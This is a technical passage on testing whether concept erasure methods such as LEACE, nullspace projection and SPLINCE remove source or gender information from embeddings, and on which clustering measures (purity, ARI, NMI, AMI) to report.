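On the Oyez and LexisNexis summaries, only the three E5 models produced clusters that matched the source. The other seven had an ARI of 0.01 or less, but their embeddings still contained source information, which an analyst who looked only for an even mix would have missed. The sparse autoencoder eraser lowered the linear probe's AUC by 0.127 to 0.204 for these seven models, which is possible only if the AUC started well above chance. When Kiepura and colleagues instead erased the k-means clusters, the AUC fell by at most 0.002, so the source signal was almost entirely separate from the clusters.

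How closely the clusters match language depends on the collection as well as the model. Nomic-v2's clusters matched language almost perfectly on the Swiss rulings (0.98) but not at all on the Swiss laws (0.00).

A text's source can distort search even when the clusters don't show it. For MiniLM embeddings of court summaries from all three sources, using LEACE with the true source labels to erase the source raised the share of searches that found a matching summary in the top ten results from 0.697 to 0.749.

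An even mix after erasure therefore means little without the score before erasure. For the policy documents, the clusters followed the source considerably with every model before erasure, so an even mix afterward would at least show that erasure had removed the dominant part of the signal. For the Oyez and LexisNexis summaries, the clusters from most models would look evenly mixed before and after.

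### Two-cluster tests on word embeddings

Researchers had already used clustering to check whether gender had been erased from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. The best-known version of this check comes from Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), which tested two debiasing methods. Hard-Debias deletes a single "gender direction" from finished embeddings. GN-GloVe trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which the user then drops.

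Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". From the rest, they took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original embeddings and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and ran k-means with k = 2. Before debiasing, the clusters matched gender with 99.9% accuracy for the first method's embeddings and 100% for the second's. After debiasing, accuracy was still 92.5% and 85.6%.

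This accuracy is the same as purity computed with gender labels. If one cluster has more male than female words, the other must have more female than male words, because the two groups are equal in size. Labeling each cluster with its most common gender therefore gives the best possible matching of clusters to genders. The score expected by chance is just over 50%.

These results are good evidence that gender remained, because k-means found it without labels. Clustering was less reliable as a measure of how much remained. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified gender in 88.88% of the words after Hard-Debias and in 96.53% after GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe therefore seemed to hide gender better than Hard-Debias when measured by clustering, but worse when measured by the classifier. The two tests used different numbers of words, which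 may explain part of the disagreement.

Later work also used the test as evidence of removal. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) reports clustering accuracy for the 100, 500 and 1,000 most gendered words of each gender and interprets lower accuracy as fewer remaining gender cues. The method deletes one of the embeddings' dominant directions before applying Hard-Debias. K-means relies on such directions, so deleting one can lower the accuracy even if a classifier could still find gender in the remaining directions.

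Some embeddings score low on the two-cluster test before any editing. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) ran the test on several sets of Dutch embeddings. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, ran it on 91 professions commonly associated with men or women, using English embeddings trained on a small collection of text. The "after" scores below are for embeddings debiased with Hard-Debias or, in one case, GN-GloVe.

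| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg, Hard-Debias | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Gonen and Goldberg, GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
| Dutch, COW-small embeddings | 100% | 100% |
| Dutch, FastText embeddings | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Yarrabelly and colleagues, professions | 58.0% | 58.3% |

Dividing 91 professions at random into two equal clusters would give an accuracy of about 54%, so the unedited embeddings in the last row were already close to chance. Hard-Debias made no measurable difference to them, though someone who saw only the 58.3% could mistake it for a success. The choice of words probably explains some of the difference between the rows. Gonen and Goldberg selected words by their position along the gender direction, which makes gender one of the largest differences among them. Yarrabelly and colleagues chose professions based on people's stereotypes, and professions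 also differ in many other ways.

### Even clusters after nullspace projection

In *Null It Out*, the paper that introduced iterative nullspace projection, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) repeated these checks with a stronger eraser. They ran 35 rounds of the method on GloVe word embeddings and clustered the 2,000 most male-biased and 2,000 most female-biased words with k = 2. They scored the clusters with V-measure, which is 0% when clusters and labels are unrelated and 100% when they match perfectly. After erasure, V-measure fell from 100% to 0.31% on the embeddings and from 83.88% to 0.44% on a two-dimensional map of the same words.

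If the two clusters are equal in size, a V-measure of 0.31% corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%, and the 92.5% accuracy that Gonen and Goldberg found after Hard-Debias corresponds to a V-measure of about 62%. By this test, nullspace projection was far more successful than Hard-Debias. But in a separate test after the projection, a neural network with one hidden layer still identified the gender of 85.0% of the words, where guessing would give 50%.

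*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compares nullspace projection with mean projection, which removes only the direction that joins the average male word and the average female word. Removing it once makes the two averages equal.

| Eraser | V-measure | Neural network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection, one deletion | 0.53% | 81.6% |
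| Nullspace projection, 35 rounds | 0.67% | 85.0% |

The V-measure for nullspace projection comes from their own run and differs slightly from the original 0.31%. The 85.0% is the original figure, which they reused after closely reproducing the earlier results.

The near-zero V-measures are almost inevitable after linear erasure. K-means with two clusters divides the embeddings with a linear boundary, and even a linear classifier trained on the gender labels reached only 49.3% accuracy after nullspace projection. K-means doesn't use the labels, so it had little chance of doing better. The two-cluster test could detect gender information after Hard-Debias because that method had left other linear differences between the groups, but it is much less likely to detect what remains after LEACE.

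Using more clusters can reveal some nonlinear differences between sources. Suppose two bills lie at −1 and 1 on a line, and two articles at −4 and 4. Both sources average 0, so LEACE leaves them unchanged. With k = 2, each cluster contains one bill and one article. With k = 3, the two bills share the middle cluster and each article has its own, so source purity rises to 1. With so few documents, some of that rise would occur by chance, but the example shows how clusters can reflect a difference in spread. K-means still detects such a difference only if it is large compared with the other differences in the data.

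Gender also remained visible at a smaller scale than the clusters. For each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest words had originally leaned towards one gender. This count correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.852 before erasure and 0.734 after it. Part of the remaining correlation may be harmless, as they point out. "Chemist" will have other scientific professions as neighbours whether or not the embedding encodes gender, and many of those words originally leaned male. Even so, two clusters can be evenly mixed while words' neighbourhoods still reflect the erased attribute.

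### How erasure can write the labels into a collection

In the cases so far, an even mix missed information that was already in the embeddings. Johansson (2024) showed in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* that erasure can also add information about the labels. This happens when the analyst fits the eraser on a whole collection and then uses those same documents.

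The central result is that, after mean projection, a nearest-average classifier never assigns a held-out document to its true source. The classifier computes the average of each source from the remaining edited documents and chooses the source whose average is nearer to the held-out document.

To see why, let $c$ be the average of both sources after erasure. Suppose the missing document lies at $x$ and its source has $n$ documents. Without it, the average of that source becomes

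$$c' = \frac{nc - x}{n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x - c' = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(x - c)$$

Removing the document moves its own source's average away from it, while the other source's average stays at $c$. The document is therefore $n/(n-1)$ times as far from its own source's average as from the other's. The only exception is a document exactly at $c$, which is equally close to both. Johansson never encountered such a document and found an accuracy of exactly 0 every time.

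An example with four documents on a line is enough to check whether an even mix shows that the source is gone. Two are bills, at −1 and 1, and two are articles, at −2 and 2, so both sources average 0.

| Document taken out | Average of its own source without it | Distance to own source | Distance to other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill at −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bill at 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Article at −2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
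| Article at 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

If the embeddings were unrelated to source, the rule would be right about half the time. A rule that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because reversing its answers makes them all correct. The proof requires only that the sources have equal averages, so it also applies to LEACE on the documents LEACE was fitted to.

To use this rule, one must already know the source of every other document. Anti-clustering needs no labels. It divides the documents into groups whose members are as unlike one another as possible, the reverse of what k-means does. There are three ways to divide the four documents into pairs:

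| Division | Total squared distance to group averages | Source purity |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and −1; 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −2 and 1; −1 and 2 | 9 | 0.50 |
| −2 and 2; −1 and 1 | 10 | 1.00 |

K-means picks the first division because it has the smallest total, and both of its clusters are perfectly mixed. Anti-clustering picks the last, which is the division by source, because the total is largest when the groups have the same average, and erasure has made the sources' averages equal.

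The k-means clusters are more mixed than chance would make them. Their source purity is 0.50, while random pairs of these four documents would average 0.67. In a small collection, source purity below chance can therefore be a sign that the eraser was fitted on the same documents.

### Johansson's experiments

Johansson tested this on documents labelled as positive or negative in sentiment, and on random numbers with random labels. The test represented the documents with either word counts (1,024 dimensions) or the language model BERT (768 dimensions). The eraser was iterative nullspace projection, which the proof does not cover in general.

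Linear classifiers trained on part of an edited collection and tested on the rest did worse than chance. Their accuracy fell to zero almost immediately with word counts, but took more rounds to do so with BERT, especially in larger collections. A document's nearest neighbour also tended to have the opposite label.

Johansson then ran an anti-clustering program with two groups and computed purity against the erased labels. The groups often matched the labels perfectly. This happened even with the random data, where the labels had been unrelated to the numbers before erasure, so the edit itself had added the label information.

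A measure that compares the groups as a whole did not detect this. Johansson used maximum mean discrepancy to estimate how much the distributions of positive and negative documents differed. Over the rounds of erasure, the labels became easier to recover from the arrangement of individual documents, yet the discrepancy fell steadily, which would normally suggest that the labels were disappearing. Source purity from ordinary k-means can mislead in the same way.

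Anti-clustering worked best when the embeddings had many more dimensions than documents. Johansson does not have a full explanation, but for mean projection a simple geometric argument accounts for much of it. If there are more dimensions than documents, two groups of unedited documents will practically never have the same average. Mean projection deletes the direction in which the averages of the two labelled groups differ, and no other two groups have averages that differ only in that direction. After the edit, the original labels are therefore the only division with equal averages. If there are many more documents than dimensions, a vast number of other divisions have almost equal averages, and the search will probably return one of those instead.

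### Does this affect the policy documents?

The policy collection has more documents per dimension than the cases in which anti-clustering works best. It has 1,902 to 3,211 documents, and the embeddings have 384 to 1,024 dimensions, which gives about 1.9 to 8.4 documents per dimension. So anti-clustering would probably not recover the sources, although Fan and colleagues did not test this.

The rule that is always wrong would still get every one of their edited documents wrong, because they fitted LEACE on the whole collection. But with 1,304 bills, each bill is only 1.0008 times as far from the average of the other bills as from the average of the articles. That difference is too small to have much effect on k-means or topic purity.

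It could matter more for probes. Johansson saw classifiers fall below chance even with a moderate number of dimensions. An analyst who cross-validated a probe on the documents used to fit the eraser might read a very low score as proof of thorough erasure.

The 888 news articles that Fan and colleagues used to test erasure of language are a closer case, since three of the ten embedding models have more dimensions (1,024) than there are articles. Each search in that test is for an article in another language, so an edit that moves articles closer to those with a different label could make the results look better than they are.

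This effect is larger for languages with fewer articles. When embeddings are measured from the common average, the dot products between an article's embedding $x$ and those of the other $n-1$ articles in its language average $-\lVert x\rVert^2/(n-1)$, while its dot products with articles in another language average zero. The difference is about 0.2% of $\lVert x\rVert^2$ for a language with 444 articles and 1.5% for one with 66, which is about as many as there are in Chinese.

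Held-out results suggest that this effect explains little of the improvement. Kiepura and colleagues fitted LEACE on E5-small embeddings of some of the news articles and searched with others. The share of searches that found the partner article in the top ten results still rose from 0.597 to 0.877.

Johansson's remedy is also to fit the eraser on a reserved part of the collection and use only the rest. The edited documents then don't affect the averages, so the edit cannot add information about their labels to their arrangement. However, a small linear signal remains, as in the held-out policy documents. The analyst also has to give up the reserved documents, which is a considerable loss in a collection of a few hundred.

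Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on who will use the embeddings. Anti-clustering is a minor concern for a researcher who clusters a few thousand bills and articles for her own analysis, and the source of each document is not secret. But if someone erases the authors' gender from a small set of embeddings and then publishes them, a reader could recover the gender labels without having any to start with.

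## What happens when the sources cover different topics?

If bills and newspapers cover different subjects, even clusters that match the topics perfectly will contain uneven mixes of sources. Suppose a researcher has 100 bills and 100 news articles, and 80 of the bills and 20 of the articles are about health, while the rest are about sport. One cluster for health and one for sport would have a source purity of 0.80, even if the bills and articles were written in exactly the same style.

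### The floor set by topic coverage

When each topic has its own cluster, the most common source in a cluster is simply the most common source for that topic. Source purity then equals

$$F = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,\max_j \Pr(\text{source } j \mid \text{topic } t)$$

where $n_t$ is the number of documents on topic $t$. This is the average over topics of the largest source's share, weighted by topic size. In the example $F$ is 0.80, although the lowest possible source purity for this collection is 0.50.

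Dividing the topics more finely cannot bring source purity below $F$, because splitting a cluster never lowers purity. Clusters that mix topics can bring it below $F$, but the drop is limited. If topic purity is $p$, a share $p$ of the documents have the most common topic in their cluster, and a share $F$ come from the main source for their topic. At least $p + F - 1$ of the documents must do both. Those in the same cluster share a source, so source purity is at least $p + F - 1$. With $F$ at 0.80 and topic purity at 0.90, source purity cannot fall below 0.70. If source purity fell to 0.50, topic purity could be at most 0.70, so clusters with an even mix of sources would follow the topics poorly in this collection.

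A source purity of 0.80 after erasure could therefore mean that the clusters follow topics closely or that they still reflect style. Shuffling the documents among the clusters doesn't distinguish the two, because it breaks the clusters' link to topic as well as to style. An analyst needs topic labels to compute $F$ as a reference point.

### Two hundred documents before and after LEACE

Suppose the embedding of each document has two coordinates, $t$ and $s$, where $t$ is +1 for health and −1 for sport, and $s$ is +1 for bills and −1 for articles. Because most bills are about health, $t$ averages 0.6 for bills and −0.6 for articles. LEACE has to remove this difference as well as the difference in $s$. It subtracts (0.6, 1) from every bill and adds it to every article, which leaves $t - 0.6s$ in the first coordinate and 0 in the second.

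| Documents | Number | Before | First coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health bills | 80 | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Health articles | 20 | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| Sport bills | 20 | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |
| Sport articles | 80 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

The average bill is now at (80 × 0.4 − 20 × 1.6)/100 = 0, and the average article is at (20 × 1.6 − 80 × 0.4)/100 = 0. The averages are equal, so no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

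With k = 2, k-means separates the topics, so topic purity is 1. Source purity is 0.80, the floor set by coverage. With k = 4, each row of the table gets its own cluster and source purity is 1, even though the source is linearly guarded. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy either. Topic predicts source, so the cut-off at zero that separates the topics also identifies the source of 80% of the documents.

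Within a topic, a linear rule separates bills from articles even better. Among the health documents, every bill has a first coordinate below 1 and every article has one above 1. A cut-off at −1 separates the sport documents in the same way. Before erasure, bills and articles on the same topic had the same first coordinate. But a larger share of the bills was about health, so the two sources had different averages, and LEACE had to shift bills and articles on the same topic apart to make those averages equal.

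The shift also brings the two largest groups closer together. A health bill is now closer to a sport article (0.8) than to a health article (1.2). Before erasure, these distances were 2.8 and 2.

A stronger association can make the clusters worse. If 90 of the health documents are bills and 90 of the sport documents are articles, the four values become 0.2, 1.8, −1.8 and −0.2. The best solution with k = 2 now puts either the ten health articles or the ten sport bills in one cluster and everything else in the other. Topic purity is 0.55, compared with at least 0.90 before erasure. Source purity is also 0.55, so an analyst who computed only that score would probably think the erasure had worked. In this example, the best solution switches to this split when the main source's share of each topic passes about 87%.

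In the extreme case, the embedding contains only $t$ and nothing about style. The sources' averages of $t$ still differ, so LEACE deletes that coordinate and puts every document at the same point.

### How balanced are the tested collections?

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) describes this side effect. It calls earlier erasers overzealous because they also remove some of the features a model should use.

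Fan and colleagues assume in their model that topic and source are uncorrelated, in which case LEACE removes only source directions. When the two are correlated, topic contributes to the covariance between embeddings and source, so the directions LEACE removes point partly towards topic. They note that attributes such as source do correlate with content in practice, and that language, for example, can stand in for topic or geography.

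The problem is small for the policy documents because each source contributes at most 64 documents per topic. For the 2,610 bills and articles in Kiepura and colleagues' rebuilt set, $F$ is at most 21 × 64/2,610, or 0.515, barely above the minimum of 0.50. With all three sources, it is at most 0.42, and the minimum is 0.41.

The executive orders are less balanced across topics. None are about culture, so a perfect cluster on culture would contain no orders, no matter how well the eraser worked. This hardly affects $F$, because purity counts only the largest source in each topic, and the orders are usually outnumbered. LEACE can still remove some topic information along with the source information. That probably doesn't explain the weak results when orders were paired with news, because every model improved when the same orders were paired with bills.

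The Swiss court collection includes each ruling in German, French and Italian by design, so language and subject cannot be associated. Some of the largest improvements in search come from this collection. Kiepura and colleagues say they did not study how an association between language and subject affects erasure.

Natural collections are rarely this balanced. Newspapers cover sport and crime far more than a legislature does, and most executive orders concern the work of government. A researcher could balance a collection by sampling equally from each topic, but she would need to know the topics first.

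### Why overall and within-topic erasure conflict

He and colleagues prove that the leak within topics in the 200-document example is unavoidable. Their proof separates the covariance between embeddings and source into two parts. With two topics and two sources, and with $s$ now coded as 1 for bills and 0 for articles,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,s) = \underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1}_{\text{within topics}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)}_{\text{between topics}}$$

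Here $q$ is the share of documents about health, and the subscripts 1 and 0 refer to health and sport. For the documents on each topic, $c$ is the covariance with source, $\rho$ is the share that are bills, and $\mu$ is the average embedding.

LEACE makes the left side zero. If the topics still have different averages and different shares of bills, the between-topic part is not zero, so the within-topic part must cancel it. A linear probe can then detect the source in at least one topic. In the 200-document example, the between-topic part is 0.25 × 0.6 × 1.28, or 0.192, and the covariance within each topic is −0.192.

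An eraser that removes the within-topic part leaves the between-topic part, so the average bill still differs from the average article. When topic and source are associated, both parts can be zero only if the topics have the same average embedding, in which case no linear signal of topic is left.

The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasers. He and colleagues prove that if topic and source are associated, embeddings that are completely independent of source but keep some information about topic must still carry information about source among documents on the same topic.

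Even when topic and source are not associated, erasing source overall doesn't guarantee that it is erased within each topic. For example, in a balanced collection, a single coordinate could be +1 for health bills and sport articles and −1 for health articles and sport bills. This coordinate is independent of source, but anyone who knows a document's topic can use it to identify the source.

### The tests on images

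He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings, so their measurements may not carry over to text. They chose one label to preserve, which corresponds to topic, and another to erase, which corresponds to source.

The first collection, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of faces. The tests used 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and embeddings from four vision models. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the preserved label and could use a linear probe or a neural network reached an average AUC of 0.860 to 0.900 within groups.

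Most of that information was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker had an average AUC of only 0.579. This rose to 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest association, which fits the theorem.

The second collection had 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The preserved label was a collapsed lung, and the erased label was a chest tube, a treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUCs for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The table's last column is for a version of LEACE that works within diagnosis groups. "Best attacker" means the better of a linear probe and a neural network, chosen on separate validation data.

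| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | Within-group LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube overall, best attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

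LEACE made a collapsed lung much harder for a linear probe to detect, especially in patients with a tube. The neural network lost little accuracy, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a form a linear probe couldn't use. In the 200-document example, LEACE also moved the health bills closest to the sport documents.

Tests within diagnosis groups show that, after LEACE, the embeddings still revealed information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gives. A hospital might miss this if it only compared the AUC of an attacker who knows only the diagnosis (0.886) with that of the best attacker without the diagnosis after LEACE (0.804).

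The conflict in the theorem accounts for only part of this leak. When He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same embeddings they released, which removes sampling error, a linear attacker had an AUC of 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. With the within-group version of the eraser, these fell to 0.502 and 0.483. The linear leak forced by the conflict is therefore small here, and the neural network recovered much more.

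Purity would not detect the association. Most images of both healthy and collapsed lungs show no tube, so clusters that perfectly separated the diagnoses would have a tube purity of 0.926, which equals the share of images without a tube. $F$ rises above its minimum only when the most common source differs between topics.

A simpler edit did more harm than LEACE. It subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, much as an analyst might subtract each source's average from its documents. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube rose from 0.877 before the edit to 0.944 after it. The tube is so closely tied to the diagnosis that the subtraction creates a new difference between these patients' images with and without a tube.

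### Erasing within each topic

The within-group version, which He and colleagues call task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), is their response to the conflict. It finds the directions that separate the sources within each topic and removes them all with a single linear formula. Fitting it requires topic and source labels, but applying it to new documents does not.

In the 200-document example, TC-LEACE moves all the health documents to (1, 0.6) and all the sport documents to (−1, −0.6), so bills and articles on the same topic have identical embeddings. The two topics are still separate, and clusters that match them have a source purity of 0.80.

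TC-LEACE does not achieve overall linear guardedness. The average bill is at (0.6, 0.36) and the average article at (−0.6, −0.36), so a linear probe can predict the source better than a constant guess. This is harmless for a researcher who wants clusters by topic, since bills in her collection are more often about health. It would matter to someone who needed to hide the source from people who don't know the topic.

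On the X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear probe's loss in diagnostic AUC from 0.176 to 0.042. Within groups, the best attacker did about as well after TC-LEACE as after LEACE. But the overall tube AUC would make TC-LEACE look like the worse eraser (0.857, against 0.804 for LEACE). Source purity could mislead in the same way, because it also counts what can be inferred about the source from the topic.

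TC-LEACE's benefit depends on a strong association. On the faces, it helped mainly with the most closely associated third of the 85 pairs, and its advantage across all of them was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Small groups are another difficulty. Only about 100 X-rays in the fitting data had a tube but no collapsed lung. Among all the images without a collapsed lung, a linear attacker detected the tube better after TC-LEACE (an AUC of 0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). He and colleagues tested only labels with two values. The bills and articles have 21 topics and two sources, so TC-LEACE could remove up to 21 directions. It would have to estimate each of them from at most 128 documents in a space of at least 384 dimensions.

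### Preserving the link with topic

SPLINCE, the final name of the method described earlier as SPLICE, combines overall erasure with an unchanged covariance between embeddings and topic:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xs} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P\,\Sigma_{xt} = \Sigma_{xt}$$

Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one that moves the embeddings least.

In the 200-document example, the covariance with topic is (1, 0.6) before erasure and (0.64, 0) after LEACE. SPLINCE restores the original covariance by placing the documents on a different line and stretching the distances between them by a factor of 1.8. Their order and relative distances stay the same as after LEACE, so k-means finds the same clusters and both purity scores are unchanged. SPLINCE moves the documents further from their original positions than LEACE does, with a mean squared change of 2.1 compared with 1.4.

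With more dimensions, SPLINCE can stretch some directions more than others, which might help k-means follow the topics. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* doesn't test clustering, but it proves that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained afterwards without a penalty on large weights. This is because both methods delete the same directions, and the classifier can undo any stretching of the rest.

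With such a penalty, the two methods differ. In one experiment, researchers erased language from multilingual E5 embeddings of comments in English, German and French, then trained a classifier to detect toxic comments. Toxicity was correlated with language in the training data but not in the test data. As that correlation became stronger, SPLINCE's lead over LEACE grew, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-performing group. A second experiment, on gender and profession in short biographies, showed the same pattern.

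Keeping the covariance doesn't keep a model's behaviour the same, however. The goal of another test was to erase gender stereotypes from the language model Llama 2 7B but preserve factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Before erasure, a one-point rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE.

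SPLINCE doesn't resolve the conflict between overall and within-topic erasure. It makes the source averages equal and keeps the topic averages apart, so the sources must still differ within at least one topic. On the X-rays, results for retrained linear probes were within 0.009 of those for LEACE. SPLINCE can also distort the embeddings, because it preserves their covariance with topic even if that moves them further from the originals. There is no theory yet of when it should outperform LEACE.

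Both methods need topic labels only for the documents used to fit them. A researcher could label a sample by hand, fit the eraser on it and apply it to the rest of her collection. But 500 labelled bills and articles across 21 topics would give her only about 12 documents per topic from each source, too few to estimate within-topic differences reliably.

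## Which measures should be reported beside purity?

For topic labels, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is the most useful measure to report beside purity. It averages zero for random clusters and falls when an analyst splits topics into unnecessary clusters. For source labels, ARI can mislead, and purity compared with a proper chance level works better. Neither measure can show that erasure has removed the source information from the embeddings, so a full test also needs probes and searches.

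The earlier example, with twelve documents, three topics, two sources and three clusters, shows how the common measures differ. The table below gives scores for that clustering and three less useful ones: six pairs, each with one topic and one source; twelve clusters of one document; and a single cluster of all twelve. All scores use topic labels.

| Clustering | Purity | Inverse purity | Harmonic mean | V-measure (NMI) | AMI | ARI |
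|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| After erasure | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Six pairs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Each document alone | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One cluster | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only inverse purity, the harmonic mean and ARI are higher for the clusters after erasure than for the six pairs, and inverse purity is highest for the single cluster.

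### ARI and pairs of documents

Twelve documents make 66 pairs. Suppose $C$ pairs share a cluster, $L$ pairs share a label and $a$ pairs share both. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(C + L) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{C \times L}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Lei and colleagues credit this version to Hubert and Arabie's *Comparing Partitions* (1985). $E$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. *CALLIOPE* (2026) defines the chance correction using random permutations of the cluster labels that keep cluster sizes fixed.

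| Clustering | Labels | Share a cluster | Share a label | Share both | Expected | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | Topic | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4.9 | 0.08 |
| After erasure | Topic | 18 | 18 | 12 | 4.9 | 0.54 |
| Before erasure | Source | 18 | 30 | 14 | 8.2 | 0.37 |
| After erasure | Source | 18 | 30 | 6 | 8.2 | −0.14 |
| Each document alone | Topic | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

After erasure, the cluster of four health documents contributes six pairs on the same topic. Each of the other two clusters has three documents on one topic and contributes three pairs, for a total of twelve. The source score is negative because every cluster has two bills and two articles, a more even mix than random clusters would usually have. In a collection of 2,600 documents with 21 clusters, a perfectly even mix would score about −0.001.

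ARI avoids several faults of purity. It doesn't reward tiny clusters, it counts every label in a cluster instead of only the most common one, and it falls when a topic's documents are scattered across clusters. But it gives extra weight to large topics. A topic with 400 documents has 79,800 pairs of documents and one with 40 has 780, so a topic with ten times the documents carries about a hundred times the weight. Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, warns that ARI mostly reflects the largest clusters when sizes are unequal. The cap of 64 documents per topic and source makes this a minor problem in the policy collection.

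The problem is greater for source labels when there are many more clusters than sources. Suppose 1,300 bills fill ten clusters and 1,300 articles fill another ten. Source purity is 1, but ARI is only 0.10, because most pairs of bills are in different clusters. An analyst who saw this ARI might think the sources were well mixed. Kiepura and colleagues used two to eight clusters when they compared clusters with sources, which avoids most of this effect.

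Choosing purity or ARI can also change which embedding model looks best. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, MiniLM had a higher topic purity than GIST-large on bills and news after erasure (0.507 against 0.492) but a lower ARI (0.268 against 0.295).

### Mutual information and V-measure

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a document's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. Entropy, written $H$, measures that uncertainty in bits. Three equally common topics have an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Before erasure, each cluster in the example is split evenly between two topics, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information $I$ is therefore $1.58 - 1 = 0.58$ bits.

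Rosenberg and Hirschberg's homogeneity divides $I$ by the entropy of the labels, and their completeness divides it by the entropy of the clusters. V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, which penalises imbalance. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) gives the case of a homogeneity of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.50, for which V-measure is 0.655 and the ordinary average 0.725. The usual form of normalized mutual information (NMI), which Raffel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TopicMerge*, credit to Strehl and Ghosh (2002), is the same quantity:

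$$V = \text{NMI} = \frac{2I}{H(\text{labels}) + H(\text{clusters})}$$

Homogeneity takes into account the less common labels in each cluster, which purity leaves out. In the earlier example where all 598 orders share a cluster with as many bills, source purity stays at its minimum of 0.69. Homogeneity is 0.30, NMI is 0.29 and ARI is 0.13, so all three reflect the uneven mix. But homogeneity shares purity's main fault, which is that splitting a cluster can never lower the score.

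Completeness only partly offsets this. Putting each document in its own cluster gives a V-measure of 0.61, nearly as high as the 0.66 for the clusters after erasure. Published advice conflicts. *A Methodological Framework for Measuring Spatial Labeling Similarity* (2025) describes NMI as robust when the number of clusters varies, but *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) warns that V-measure favours more clusters. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) cites one comparison in which several versions of NMI ranked among the best measures and another in which all versions drifted as the number of clusters grew.

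A calculation for 2,600 documents with 21 equal topics supports the warning. Random clusters of equal size have an average NMI of about 0.03 with 26 clusters, 0.15 with 130, 0.24 with 260 and 0.47 with 1,300. Purity shows nearly the same growth. NMI can also be high despite mistakes. In one of Fränti's examples, it is 0.96 even though 18 of 100 cluster centres are in the wrong place.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the mutual information to expect by chance, $E[I]$, from both the score and its maximum:

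$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(\text{labels}) + H(\text{clusters})\big) - E[I]}$$

Lei and colleagues trace the adjustment in adjusted mutual information (AMI) to Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), who wanted to remove the bias towards more clusters. AMI can differ greatly from normalized mutual information (NMI), although Fränti lists the two as equivalent. When each document is its own cluster, NMI is 0.61 and AMI is 0. In the tests on animal images, AMI and V-measure correlated above 0.92 for methods that worked well, but diverged for one that produced more than 200 clusters.

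AMI is therefore a reasonable alternative to ARI, especially when topics differ a lot in size. It penalizes splitting a topic into a few pure clusters less than ARI does. The six pairs have an AMI of 0.59, just above the 0.57 for the clusters after erasure, even though no pair contains both a bill and an article.

### Inverse purity and its harmonic mean

Inverse purity reverses the question that purity asks. For each topic, the analyst finds the cluster with the most documents on that topic, adds up these counts and divides by the number of documents:

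$$\text{inverse purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i\, n_{ij}$$

Splitting a cluster can never raise this score, so the score penalises scattering a class across clusters, which purity ignores. However, it is 1 when everything is in one cluster.

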